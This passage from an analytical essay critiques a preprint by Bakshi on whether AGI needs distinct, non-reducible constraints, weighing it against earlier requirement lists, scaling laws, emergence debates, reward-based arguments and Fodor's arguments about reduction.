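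Dealing with such people falls under incentive compatibility, the top rung. Economists call an arrangement incentive compatible when honesty is in each participant's interest. One example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at $100 gains nothing by bidding any other amount. If she bids less, she may lose the painting when she could have bought it for under $100. If she bids more, she may win it but have to pay over $100. Bakshi's constraint requires a general intelligence to understand arrangements like this, see its own place in them, and behave in ways that satisfy their conditions.

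Each of the five bridges describes a system that has one capacity and lacks the next. If the description is coherent, the two requirements are different, which is what Bakshi needs at this stage. Some descriptions are better supported than others. Pearl's mathematics supports the one about causes, and octopuses come close to being a real case of the one about bodies and culture. They have capable bodies and learn well, but most live alone and die soon after breeding, so no octopus learns from its mother.

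The bridge between culture and institutions is weaker because it depends on the word "formal". Bakshi uses the economist Douglass North's definition of an institution, which includes informal norms and conventions as well as laws. By that definition, the healers' customs about who may learn the remedies, and from whom, are an institution. Cultural transmission can occur without formal institutions, as Bakshi says, but it is much harder to imagine without any institutions at all. The last bridge, which involves bargaining between two parties that no institution governs, has a similar problem.

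### How many levels are there?

Bakshi's count of the levels varies. The four lenses have one level each, and the section on non-reducibility adds two finer ones, one for the interface between an agent and its environment and one for biology and feeling, so the ladder has six rungs. But the map of all twenty-three constraints has five bands, and the full table uses thirteen labels, including "epistemological" and "computational/diachronic".

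Bakshi appeals to Fodor to separate constraints at different levels. To separate constraints at the same level, Bakshi relies on the criteria for keeping a constraint and on replies to particular proposals for merging two of them. Institutional intelligence and incentive compatibility are in the same band on the map but on different rungs of the ladder, so it is unclear which kind of argument should apply to them. The same problem arises when Bakshi introduces five replies as concerning constraints at the same level, since the first compares embodiment with symbol grounding, which the ladder places on different rungs.

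A sympathetic reader could drop the count and judge each pair of constraints separately, but that would be a lot of work because twenty-three constraints form 253 pairs. The five bridges and five replies cover nine of them, with one pair appearing twice. For most of the rest, Bakshi relies on the general argument from Fodor.

### Two kinds of non-reducibility

Bakshi takes two claims from that general argument. One is ontological non-reducibility, the claim that the constraints pick out distinct kinds. It rests on multiple realizability. A symbol might be grounded through eyes, sonar or a thermometer, and an incentive problem might arise among people, companies or programs. Bakshi argues that no bridge law could link incentive compatibility to symbol grounding without losing the generalizations that make each useful.

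Bakshi acknowledges that this extends Fodor's argument by analogy and describes the original as being about the natural sciences, which is not quite right because Fodor's main example came from economics. The more doubtful step is from sciences to requirements. A payment consists of shells, paper or ink, so it makes sense to ask whether economics reduces to the physics of those materials, but an incentive problem does not consist of grounded symbols in the same way.

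Explanatory non-reducibility is the claim that even a complete account of one constraint would not explain another. A full theory of how the machine doctor's word "fever" connects to feverish patients would not explain why some patients lie to their doctors. Most of the objections to Fodor do not refute this claim. Someone could follow Kim in doubting that mixed kinds belong in science, or believe that everything at every level is ultimately physical, and still agree that the theory of the word "fever" would not explain the lying.

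Bakshi therefore concludes from explanatory non-reducibility that reaching AGI requires progress on every constraint. Researchers who expect to get there by solving only grounding, or only embodiment, are in Bakshi's view assuming that the solved constraint will take care of the others. Bakshi argues that this assumption is false if no constraint explains another. The argument adds a claim about what engineers can achieve to one about what theories can explain. Bakshi also derives five predictions from it that experiments could refute.

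### Two proposed mergers

Bakshi argues that embodiment and symbol grounding are separate because a body is neither sufficient nor necessary for grounding, even if it seems the obvious way to connect words with things. A robot could have a body, but the wiring between its sensors and its concepts could be so faulty that its symbols didn't refer reliably to anything. A system with no biological body could ground its symbols through instruments.

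The reply shows that the two definitions differ, but the evidence for them overlaps a good deal. Bakshi supports symbol grounding with George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience, as when we speak of "grasping" an idea. The same theory is the main support for embodiment. If it were wrong, the case for both constraints would be weaker, which is a problem for a list whose entries are meant to be independent.

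Another proposal is that a self-model includes continuity of identity. Bakshi answers that a self-model represents a system's states at one time, while continuity connects its states over time. Some people with severe amnesia show that the two are at least partly separable, because they can describe how they feel now but form almost no lasting memories of what happens to them. This reply seems stronger than the one about embodiment, but it may prove less than Bakshi wants, since Bakshi also describes the self-model as representing a subject "with a history", which already involves time.

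### What Bakshi concedes

Humans are the only general intelligence available for study, so a requirement drawn from them may be peculiar to them. Someone who had seen only birds might conclude that flight requires feathers. The necessity criterion is supposed to filter out such mistakes, but Bakshi admits that the method is "easier to state than to discharge".

Bakshi says the case for necessity is stronger for symbol grounding and causal reasoning than for embodiment and social intelligence. The claim that no system without a body could be generally intelligent goes beyond the evidence, and Bakshi defends only the more moderate view that bodies provide cognitive structures that language training cannot. Bakshi also finds it harder to show that a general intelligence must take part in cultural transmission than to show that it needs the products of that transmission. Bakshi says the literature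 does not settle whether institutions make an individual AGI insufficient or "merely incomplete".

Bakshi calls the other seventeen constraints candidates and expects later work to merge or demote some of them. This caution is justified, and perhaps should go further. For at least five of them (curiosity, continuity of identity, layered learning, emotion and valuation, and intrinsic goal formation), Bakshi leaves open in the appendix whether general intelligence needs them. Necessity is one of the four criteria and part of what Bakshi means by "constraint", so on a strict reading these five should not be on the list yet. Bakshi also doesn't estimate how hard each constraint would be to meet.

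### Earlier lists of requirements

Others drew up such lists before Bakshi. The best-known modern example is in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), in which four cognitive scientists described "core ingredients" of human learning that the neural networks of the time mostly lacked. Two of these appear in infancy. One is intuitive physics. Babies of about two months already expect objects to keep existing, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. The other is intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and act on them.

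The remaining ingredients mostly concern how people learn so much from so little. People build causal models of what they see, assemble new concepts from familiar parts (compositionality), and use earlier tasks to learn later ones faster (learning-to-learn). Lake and colleagues added that the brain must have quick ways of using these rich models, since people understand a new scene in a fraction of a second.

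Their main illustration was Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A neural network called DQN had learned to play 49 Atari games and matched or beat human performance on 29, but it did badly at Frostbite. After 924 hours of play, it scored less than 10% of what a professional player scored after about two hours of practice. Improved versions reached 83% and 96% of the professional's score, but one of them was barely better than random play after its first two hours. Two of the authors watched expert play for about two minutes and matched the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice. This was an informal test on two people, but the gap is large enough that testing more players would probably not close it.

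People can also change their goals in the middle of a game. Someone who knows Frostbite can try to lose as quickly as possible, or to beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing him. DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal, because it had learned which actions raise the score and had no separate model of the game to use for other goals.

A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, since people come to a new game after years of experience and DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and said their point was that machines need that kind of starting knowledge too. They took no position on whether it should be built in or learned. A pretrained language model does not start from nothing either, so the Frostbite figures, though good evidence about networks from 2015 and 2016, are weak evidence about current systems.

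Both lists include causal reasoning, but they differ on how the requirements relate to one another. Lake and colleagues treated intuitive physics and intuitive psychology as causal models, and expected learning-to-learn to work better in a system that already had causal and compositional representations. On their account, progress on one ingredient should make the others more useful. They also claimed less than Bakshi does, since their article concerned machines that learn and think like people, and they said it had little bearing on AI research that doesn't draw on human cognition.

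Other lists likewise stay within a single system. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described five levels, from code through sensory modalities, concepts and thoughts to deliberation. Despite the similar vocabulary, these are layers of one mind, and he stressed that its specialized processes depend on one another. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It goes further than Bakshi by denying that language models have made progress on any of the six.

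None of these three lists gives culture, institutions or incentives its own level. These are Bakshi's main additions, and the preprint's arguments that culture and institutions are necessary are among its more tentative ones.

Lake and colleagues also considered whether enough data, rich enough tasks and far more computing power might produce their ingredients without special design. They sympathized with this hope and thought it deserved further exploration, but were not sure it was realistic. Brains with these ingredients evolved through changes in their structure over millions of years. Training, by contrast, adjusts the strengths of connections in a network with a fixed architecture, and in 2016 human researchers chose the architectures. If the ingredients depend on finding the right architecture, they argued, more data might not help.

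## Why do others hold that scale is enough?

Lake and colleagues left open whether far more data and computing power could produce the ingredients on their list without anyone designing them in. Many AI researchers think the history of their field suggests that they could, because programs with human knowledge built in repeatedly did worse than programs that used a simpler method and more computation.

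### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have won "by a large margin". Most computer-chess researchers wanted programs to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves. Go programs succeeded twenty years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, methods that encoded human knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation.

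Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who treats the available computing power as fixed can improve a program only by adding human knowledge. This always helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the added knowledge makes it harder to use methods that would benefit from more computation. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seem to keep benefiting. He advised researchers to build in only general methods of discovery and leave out their own accounts of space, objects or other agents.

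Someone who takes this advice can agree with Bakshi that a general intelligence must understand causes and other people. The disagreement is over whether researchers need to work on each requirement separately or whether a learning system with enough computation will meet them by itself.

The history supports the advice, but it is weaker evidence that today's methods need only more compute. Speech recognition improved because of better general methods as well as faster computers, and Sutton says that modern vision systems still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in an image. His examples also have clear measures of success, such as winning a chess game, whereas even lawyers often can't tell whether a judge has developed a doctrine well.

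### How loss falls with scale

Scaling laws made the case for computation quantitative. They concern a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

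Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was the bottleneck. Each doubling of parameters, for example, cut the loss by about 5%. The model's shape hardly mattered, and a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell roughly in step with loss on the kind used in training. Larger models also needed fewer examples to reach a given loss, so scale brings at least some gain in intelligence on Chollet's definition, which counts experience against a system.

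Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most new compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as their company's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 subjects and lower in four, including formal logic. It scored 56.5% in professional law, compared with Gopher's 44.5%, although nothing about the change was specific to law.

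Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. The second term is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text, and it shrinks as D grows. A, B, α and β are constants that determine how large these two terms are and how fast they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, they give:

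$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 \approx 1.937$$

With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the last two terms fall to 0.0382 and 0.0856, and the loss is about 1.814. This halves the part of the loss above E. The probability the model gives the correct token, as a geometric average, rises from about 14% to about 16%. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so this improvement takes about a hundred times as much compute.

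The constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original paper had rounded the constants too much and that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values. The early stop also explained why the original error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

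| | Published constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Loss at ten times both | 1.814 | 1.886 |

With the published constants, the formula gives the larger model a slightly lower loss than E, the re-estimated loss of an ideal predictor. This is a reason not to trust the formula to two decimal places, but it is not a contradiction, because the re-estimated E has a standard error of 0.03.

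Extrapolation adds more uncertainty. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap widens between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that different fitting choices can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit the details needed to check them.

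Some of the trouble comes from careless experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, varied the training settings of models with as few as 4 million parameters. They could not see a scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. The general pattern, in which loss falls smoothly but each further reduction takes more resources, therefore seems more reliable than any particular set of constants.

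### What is irreducible about the irreducible loss

Researchers often call E the irreducible loss. It measures how unpredictable the text is and, despite the shared word, has nothing to do with irreducible levels of description. If a court judgment begins "The claimant, Ms", even an ideal predictor cannot know which surname comes next. A record of fair coin tosses would have an irreducible loss of 0.69 whether or not economics reduced to physics.

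E also depends on how much of the text the predictor has already seen. The claimant's surname is hard to guess the first time it appears and easy after that. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the preceding passage gets longer, and how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. From these measurements they calculated how fast loss should fall as training data grows, and the result closely matched experiments on two collections of text.

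E does not contain Bakshi's constraints either. If institutional life has regular effects on what people write, a larger model can learn them, which reduces the other two terms. If some part of institutional life does not affect what people write, the formula does not cover it, and a model could reach E exactly and still lack whatever it would have learned from that part.

### From lower loss to new abilities

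Defenders of scaling care about lowering a model's loss because some words are very hard to predict without understanding. For example, a judgment may end with "the appeal is allowed" or "the appeal is dismissed". A model can predict the last word fairly well by learning that most appeals fail, but to do better it has to follow the argument. People write about medicine, engineering and one another's motives as well as law, so a single training objective rewards learning about all of them.

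But loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are not the last word of a judgment. A model could become much better at following legal arguments with almost no visible change in its loss. Its loss could also fall because it had learned more surnames.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from small models. Wei and colleagues suggested that further scaling might produce more of them. This encouraged those who hoped that scale would supply what was missing, but researchers could not use the smooth curves for loss to predict which abilities would come next, or when.

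Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the sudden jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer to a sum, and its errors on different digits are independent. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 33% and then 77%. If researchers give credit only for fully correct answers, steady improvement on each digit looks like a sudden jump in ability.

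This explains some of the jumps but probably not all. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't fully dispel the idea of emergence, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that some discontinuities remain even under smoother measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes one source of jumps. Models of the same size, trained on addition from different random starting points, fell into two groups, one that could handle longer sums and one that mostly could not. A researcher who trains only one model at each size will see a jump when one model falls into the weaker group and the next size up falls into the better one.

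If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a sufficiently fine measure would show an ability growing well before it becomes useful. Researchers have such measures for arithmetic, but for institutional intelligence they would first have to agree on what counts as partial success.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses a stricter notion of emergence, which is close to the idea of a level of description. A system has emergent properties when it reorganizes so that a new, often smaller description predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details. A pocket calculator is very capable, but its capabilities are not emergent because engineers put in each function. The paper concludes that language models have emergent capabilities at most, and that emergent intelligence in them is unproven. High exam scores cannot settle the question, because this definition concerns what happens inside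 the model.

### How well does loss predict task scores?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether scores improved predictably as loss fell. Scores did so on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the rest, they got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to interpret, or showed no trend. Small changes in the experimental set-up could alter the pattern. For example, scores on a commonsense quiz followed an irregular curve in one laboratory's experiments and a clean one in another's, which used a different number of answer choices.

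The figure of 39% understates the share of tasks on which scale helps, because it leaves out tasks on which scores jump late. Performance on those tasks also improved with scale, although nobody could have forecast the jump from the earlier results. The tasks on which larger models did worse are harder to reconcile with the scaling hypothesis, but the study drew on only two earlier projects and acknowledged that better techniques might overcome the difficulties it found.

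Later forecasting methods have done better. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the records of earlier models and used it to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. They also found that no simple formula fits every task, since accuracy improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on others.

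Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the relation between a model's training loss and its performance on other tasks depends mainly on its training data. Model size had little effect, and neither did replacing the transformer with quite a different architecture. A defender of scaling can conclude that progress does not need a new architecture, though a critic can answer that if data matters this much, a model may never acquire abilities that its training data does not require.

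### Is reward enough?

Another argument for a single path to general intelligence comes from reinforcement learning. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that an agent which learns to maximize reward in a rich enough environment will develop perception, language, social intelligence and the ability to generalize, because these abilities help it get more reward. For example, a squirrel that wants food needs to recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. It doesn't need a separate goal for each ability.

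Slides from a course at McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment and contrast it with the usual practice of giving each ability its own objective, such as object recognition for perception or next-word prediction for language. That practice has produced great progress in separate areas, but the results have been very hard to combine. The paper is a little awkward to cite in defence of language models, since next-word prediction is one of the specialized objectives it was meant to replace.

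If Silver and colleagues are right, a single learning process could meet all of Bakshi's constraints even if they are distinct. But this depends on the environment. A squirrel alone on an island has no thieves to outwit, so more practice there would not teach it to deal with them. To learn how institutions work, an agent presumably needs an environment that contains some, or at least a good imitation.

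In their published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree that reward can produce knowledge, learning, imitation and basic language, but they object to the assumption that the reward is a single number. Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and the need for company, which work on different time scales. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. A person who wants to persuade a friend also wants to keep the friend's trust.

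Silver and colleagues had said that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. Vamplew and colleagues answer that some good compromises are not the best choice under any set of weights. Suppose a kitchen robot can cook one of three meals. The first scores 10 for taste and 0 for health, the second scores 0 for taste and 10 for health, and the third scores 4 for both. If the weights on taste and health add up to 1, the third meal always gets 4 and at least one of the others gets 5 or more, so the robot never cooks the third meal, even though most people would choose it.

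This example shows only that weighted sums are limited. The robot would still cook the balanced meal if its reward were a different single number, the lower of the two scores. Other papers question single rewards more generally. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation, though it leaves open whether a reward that also depends on the past could express them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that putting all goals on one scale assumes they can always be compared, which people who have had to choose between a career and caring for a sick parent may doubt.

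Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent with several rewards can adapt faster when its goals change, because it has already been learning about all of them. They add that a powerful agent that maximizes a single number would be more dangerous, even if it were intelligent. These arguments give Bakshi little support, because an agent with five rewards still learns everything through one general process, and researchers would not have to solve culture, institutions and incentives one by one.

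### What the trends show

AI models' measured abilities have continued to rise. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the best score as 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and estimates that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, lists a score of 167. The index shows that average performance is rising, but not which abilities are improving.

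METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. That length was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR estimated a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

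METR corrected these figures in March 2026, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The tasks are mostly in software, and few employers would let a system that fails half the time work unsupervised.

The companies expect the trend to continue. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that if it does, AI systems could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". Both companies gain if investors believe such forecasts, although Amodei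 was arguing for a slower pace. Other prominent researchers disagree, including Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research for years and does not think language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

### Does anyone still defend scaling alone?

Hardly anyone holds that scaling alone is enough if that means training ever larger models to predict more text. The progress of the past few years could not show that it is, because the models behind the recent trends also went through a great deal of reinforcement learning, and many of them use tools or keep notes between sessions. Epoch's estimate of faster progress covers the period in which developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Even Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came from better use of the same compute.

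People do defend a broader position, that general methods that improve with computation will be enough, with engineers adding refinements as they find them. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning fit this view well because they are forms of the learning and search that Sutton recommended. Tools are harder to fit, because a model that calls a calculator relies on arithmetic that engineers built into it. That is rather like the hand-made knowledge Sutton warned against, although the model may have learned for itself when to call the calculator.

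Memory is even harder to classify. A file where a model keeps notes might be a minor refinement or a first attempt at the continuity of identity on Bakshi's list. If defenders of scaling can count every successful addition as a refinement, no result could count against their view. They would have to say in advance which results would count against it. One example is an ability that improves only when researchers build something specifically for it, even as models get better at nearly everything else.

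## Does non-reducibility imply that scaling must fall short?

Someone who believes in scaling could accept Bakshi's whole list, agree that no two entries on it are the same, and still expect a single training process to satisfy them all. Bakshi thinks this is a mistake. According to the preprint, it follows from the non-reducibility of the constraints that neither a single architectural advance nor more scaling by itself can produce AGI. Bakshi doesn't lay out the steps in between, but the argument seems to be this:

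1. A general intelligence must meet every constraint.
2. The constraints are distinct kinds, and none of them reduces to another.
3. A complete account of one constraint would therefore not explain another.
4. Scaling is a single process, and an architectural advance is a single change.
5. So neither of them can produce general intelligence.

The first three lines are about requirements and explanations, but the last is about what a process can produce. The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that a single process cannot produce what a single account cannot explain.

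Bakshi comes closest to stating this premise in the remark that an advance at one level "does not, by itself, constitute progress at the others". That is true if the constraints are distinct, but the conclusion requires that an advance at one level not cause progress at the others. Taking up running, for example, may well cause someone to sleep better, even though running and sleeping better are different things.

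Premise 1 is also open to doubt. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports the view that tests of general intelligence should not demand more of machines than of people. One of the constraints is planning over decades. Bakshi notes that people underestimate how long their plans will take and give too much weight to immediate rewards, and that institutions partly compensate for this. Bakshi can answer that an individual's ability may have collective preconditions, as when someone saves for retirement through a pension fund. But then a machine that plans well with the help of the same institutions should get the same credit.

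### Explaining and producing

In the oven, a loaf's crust browns because sugars react with amino acids, and the loaf rises because gas expands in the dough. The chemistry of browning does not explain the rising, but the single process of baking produces both, and bakers relied on it long before anyone could explain either.

Being able to explain something doesn't guarantee being able to produce it either. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that someone who could reduce everything to simple fundamental laws might still be unable to reconstruct the universe from them. But developers don't train models by working upward from known laws, so his argument doesn't directly support a critic of scaling who takes it to suggest that mastering a lower level does not bring mastery of a higher one. Developers had no theory of how people interpret contracts from which to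 derive a program, and their models learned to answer questions about contract law anyway.

Others have defended the missing premise more explicitly. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs an argument from Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They hold that the brain is a complex system, that engineers could match human intelligence only by emulating the brain in software, and that this would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. Since they think no such model of a complex system is possible, they conclude that AGI is impossible. Bakshi does not go that far, but the two arguments share the idea that a limit on theory is also a limit on engineering.

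Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the task is impossible with the mathematics we have. He also distinguishes emulation, which copies the steps by which a system works, from simulation, which only has to give the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, two programs can put a list of names in the same order by different methods. Most AI researchers need only simulation, and it doesn't have to be perfect, because people vary in intelligence and a machine only has to fall somewhere in the human range. Similarly, Rapaport argues that self-driving cars would be worth having if they caused fewer serious accidents than people do.

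A weaker version of the premise is more defensible, namely that developers might fail to produce an ability because they don't understand it well enough to recognize it. Bakers could improve their bread without chemistry because they could taste the results. Training also needs a signal that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones, and for some of the constraints, such as institutional intelligence, nobody has a good one. But this is a practical difficulty that varies between constraints, and better measurement could reduce it. It has little to do with whether the constraints belong to different levels of description.

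### Does symbol grounding realize anything?

Fodor's argument concerned the relation between a kind and whatever realizes it, as strings of shells or marks in ink can realize a payment. According to Sober, a system that has one of the realizing properties must have the higher-level property at the same time, and has it solely because of the realizing property. Once someone has handed over the shells in the right circumstances, nothing more has to happen for there to be a payment.

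Symbol grounding does not realize incentive compatibility in this way. The bridge arguments depend on this, because each describes a system that meets a lower constraint but not the next one up, and no such system could exist if the lower constraint realized the higher one. So if the bridge arguments succeed, Fodor's relation does not hold between successive constraints, although Bakshi writes that constraints at different levels have "exactly the structure Fodor identifies as precluding reduction".

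The bridges can show only that the constraints are distinct, which is a much more ordinary claim. Height and eye colour are distinct, and neither reduces to the other, but no one would appeal to the special sciences to explain why.

Bakshi could drop the analogy with Fodor and rely on explanatory non-reducibility, which the preprint already describes as what matters in practice, or could look for realization elsewhere. Bakshi cites Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on ships and argued that a ship's position is often worked out by the whole team with its instruments and procedures, not by any one sailor. Navigation in this sense does consist of lower-level activities, and crews with different equipment can realize it differently, so the analogy works here. But anyone who assembles such a crew and gets its members to do their jobs has produced navigation, whether or not navigation reduces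 to anything. Examples closer to what Fodor had in mind therefore give less reason to think that the higher level is out of reach.

### What the lower-level facts fix

Philosophers say that one set of properties supervenes on another if two things cannot differ in the first without also differing in the second. The colours and shapes on a canvas, for example, supervene on its microscopic structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) reports general agreement that reduction requires supervenience. But supervenience is not enough for reduction if reduction also requires the higher-level properties to be identical with lower-level ones. In that case, a property can be irreducible even though the lower-level facts completely fix it.

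An engineer is in the same position on a smaller scale. If the right arrangement of parts fixes a higher-level property, whoever builds that arrangement also gets the property, without needing a bridge law. Even philosophers who think an exact physical copy of a person could conceivably lack consciousness can agree that the actual laws of nature rule this out, and an engineer only has to deal with those laws.

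Bakshi's best reply is probably that some properties depend on more than the thing that has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy has the same colours and shapes, but El Greco did not paint it and it would sell for much less. Mental states may be partly like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* describes cases from Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge that seem to show that what people's thoughts are about depends partly on their surroundings. Sober warned reductionists not to assume that only what is inside a person's skin matters.

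Some of the constraints, like the price of a painting, depend on things outside the system itself. An exact duplicate of a judge would not be a judge, because nobody appointed the duplicate. Similarly, adding parameters could not by itself give a model a place in an institution or a history of taking part in one. But the duplicate would presumably reason about cases as well as the original. The reply therefore works well for status and history, but much less well for abilities, which are what most people have in mind when they ask whether scaling will be enough.

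A more important limit of supervenience is that it provides no way to find the right arrangement. A library of every possible 400-page book would contain an accurate history of the next century, but no reader could pick it out. Similarly, some setting of a large network's parameters might meet every constraint, but training might never reach it. The fact that lower-level properties fix higher-level ones removes a reason to think AGI is unbuildable, but it gives no reason to expect that scaling will build it.

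### Eyes, antibodies and alliances

Natural selection is a single process. Organisms vary, they pass on many of their traits, and some leave more descendants than others. This process produced eyes whose lenses focus light, immune systems that recognize infections, and brains that keep track of friends and rivals. Optics, immunology and social psychology are separate sciences with their own kinds and generalizations, and a complete account of the lens would not explain how a chimpanzee chooses its allies. Some animals have all three traits, so a single process can produce what no single account explains.

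Bakshi's appendix supplies much of this counterexample. It describes human intelligence as the product of millions of years of selection and credits John Holland with showing that selection among competing algorithms can produce behaviour that direct optimization does not. Bakshi argues that evolution and incentive compatibility are separate constraints, partly because evolution has no goal. This makes evolution's record harder to reconcile with the missing premise, because evolution produced these abilities without a theory of them or a plan to produce them.

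The natural reply is that selection had a rich environment to work with. Bakshi mentions scarcity, physical danger and social competition, which matter a great deal. Fish whose ancestors settled in dark caves have lost their eyes, while their relatives in rivers have kept theirs. Selection acted on both groups, but only the rivers had light. Similarly, training on text alone might produce only the abilities that text rewards.

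This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it gives up the missing premise. They accept that a single process can produce abilities at very different levels, and that whether it does so depends on what it has to work on. The question for AI is then mainly about training data and environments rather than architecture, and developers can change the data and environments. They can add recordings of robots, simulated markets or long projects with other agents, and training on all of these together would still be a single process in the same sense that selection is. Whether such additions are rich enough probably depends on the constraint.

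A defender of Bakshi can also point out that selection changed designs rather than scaling up a fixed one. As Lake and colleagues observed, evolution changed the structure of the brain, which training does not usually do to a network. Eyes and immune systems each took a long series of changes. This supports the claim that no single architectural advance will be enough, and it leaves room to doubt that training a fixed network can do as much as selection did. It does not support the view that researchers must work on each constraint separately, since selection produced both eyes and alliances without anyone working on them separately.

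Courts and markets complicate the comparison. They appeared within the last several thousand years, among people whose brains were probably much like their ancestors'. One could say that a second process, the accumulation of culture, had to take over from selection, or that the higher levels required no new kind of brain.

### Minds made of other materials

Multiple realizability is an odd premise for an argument about the limits of machines, because Fodor's own examples of it included thinking automata. If intelligence is multiply realizable, it can be built in more ways than if it depended on one particular material.

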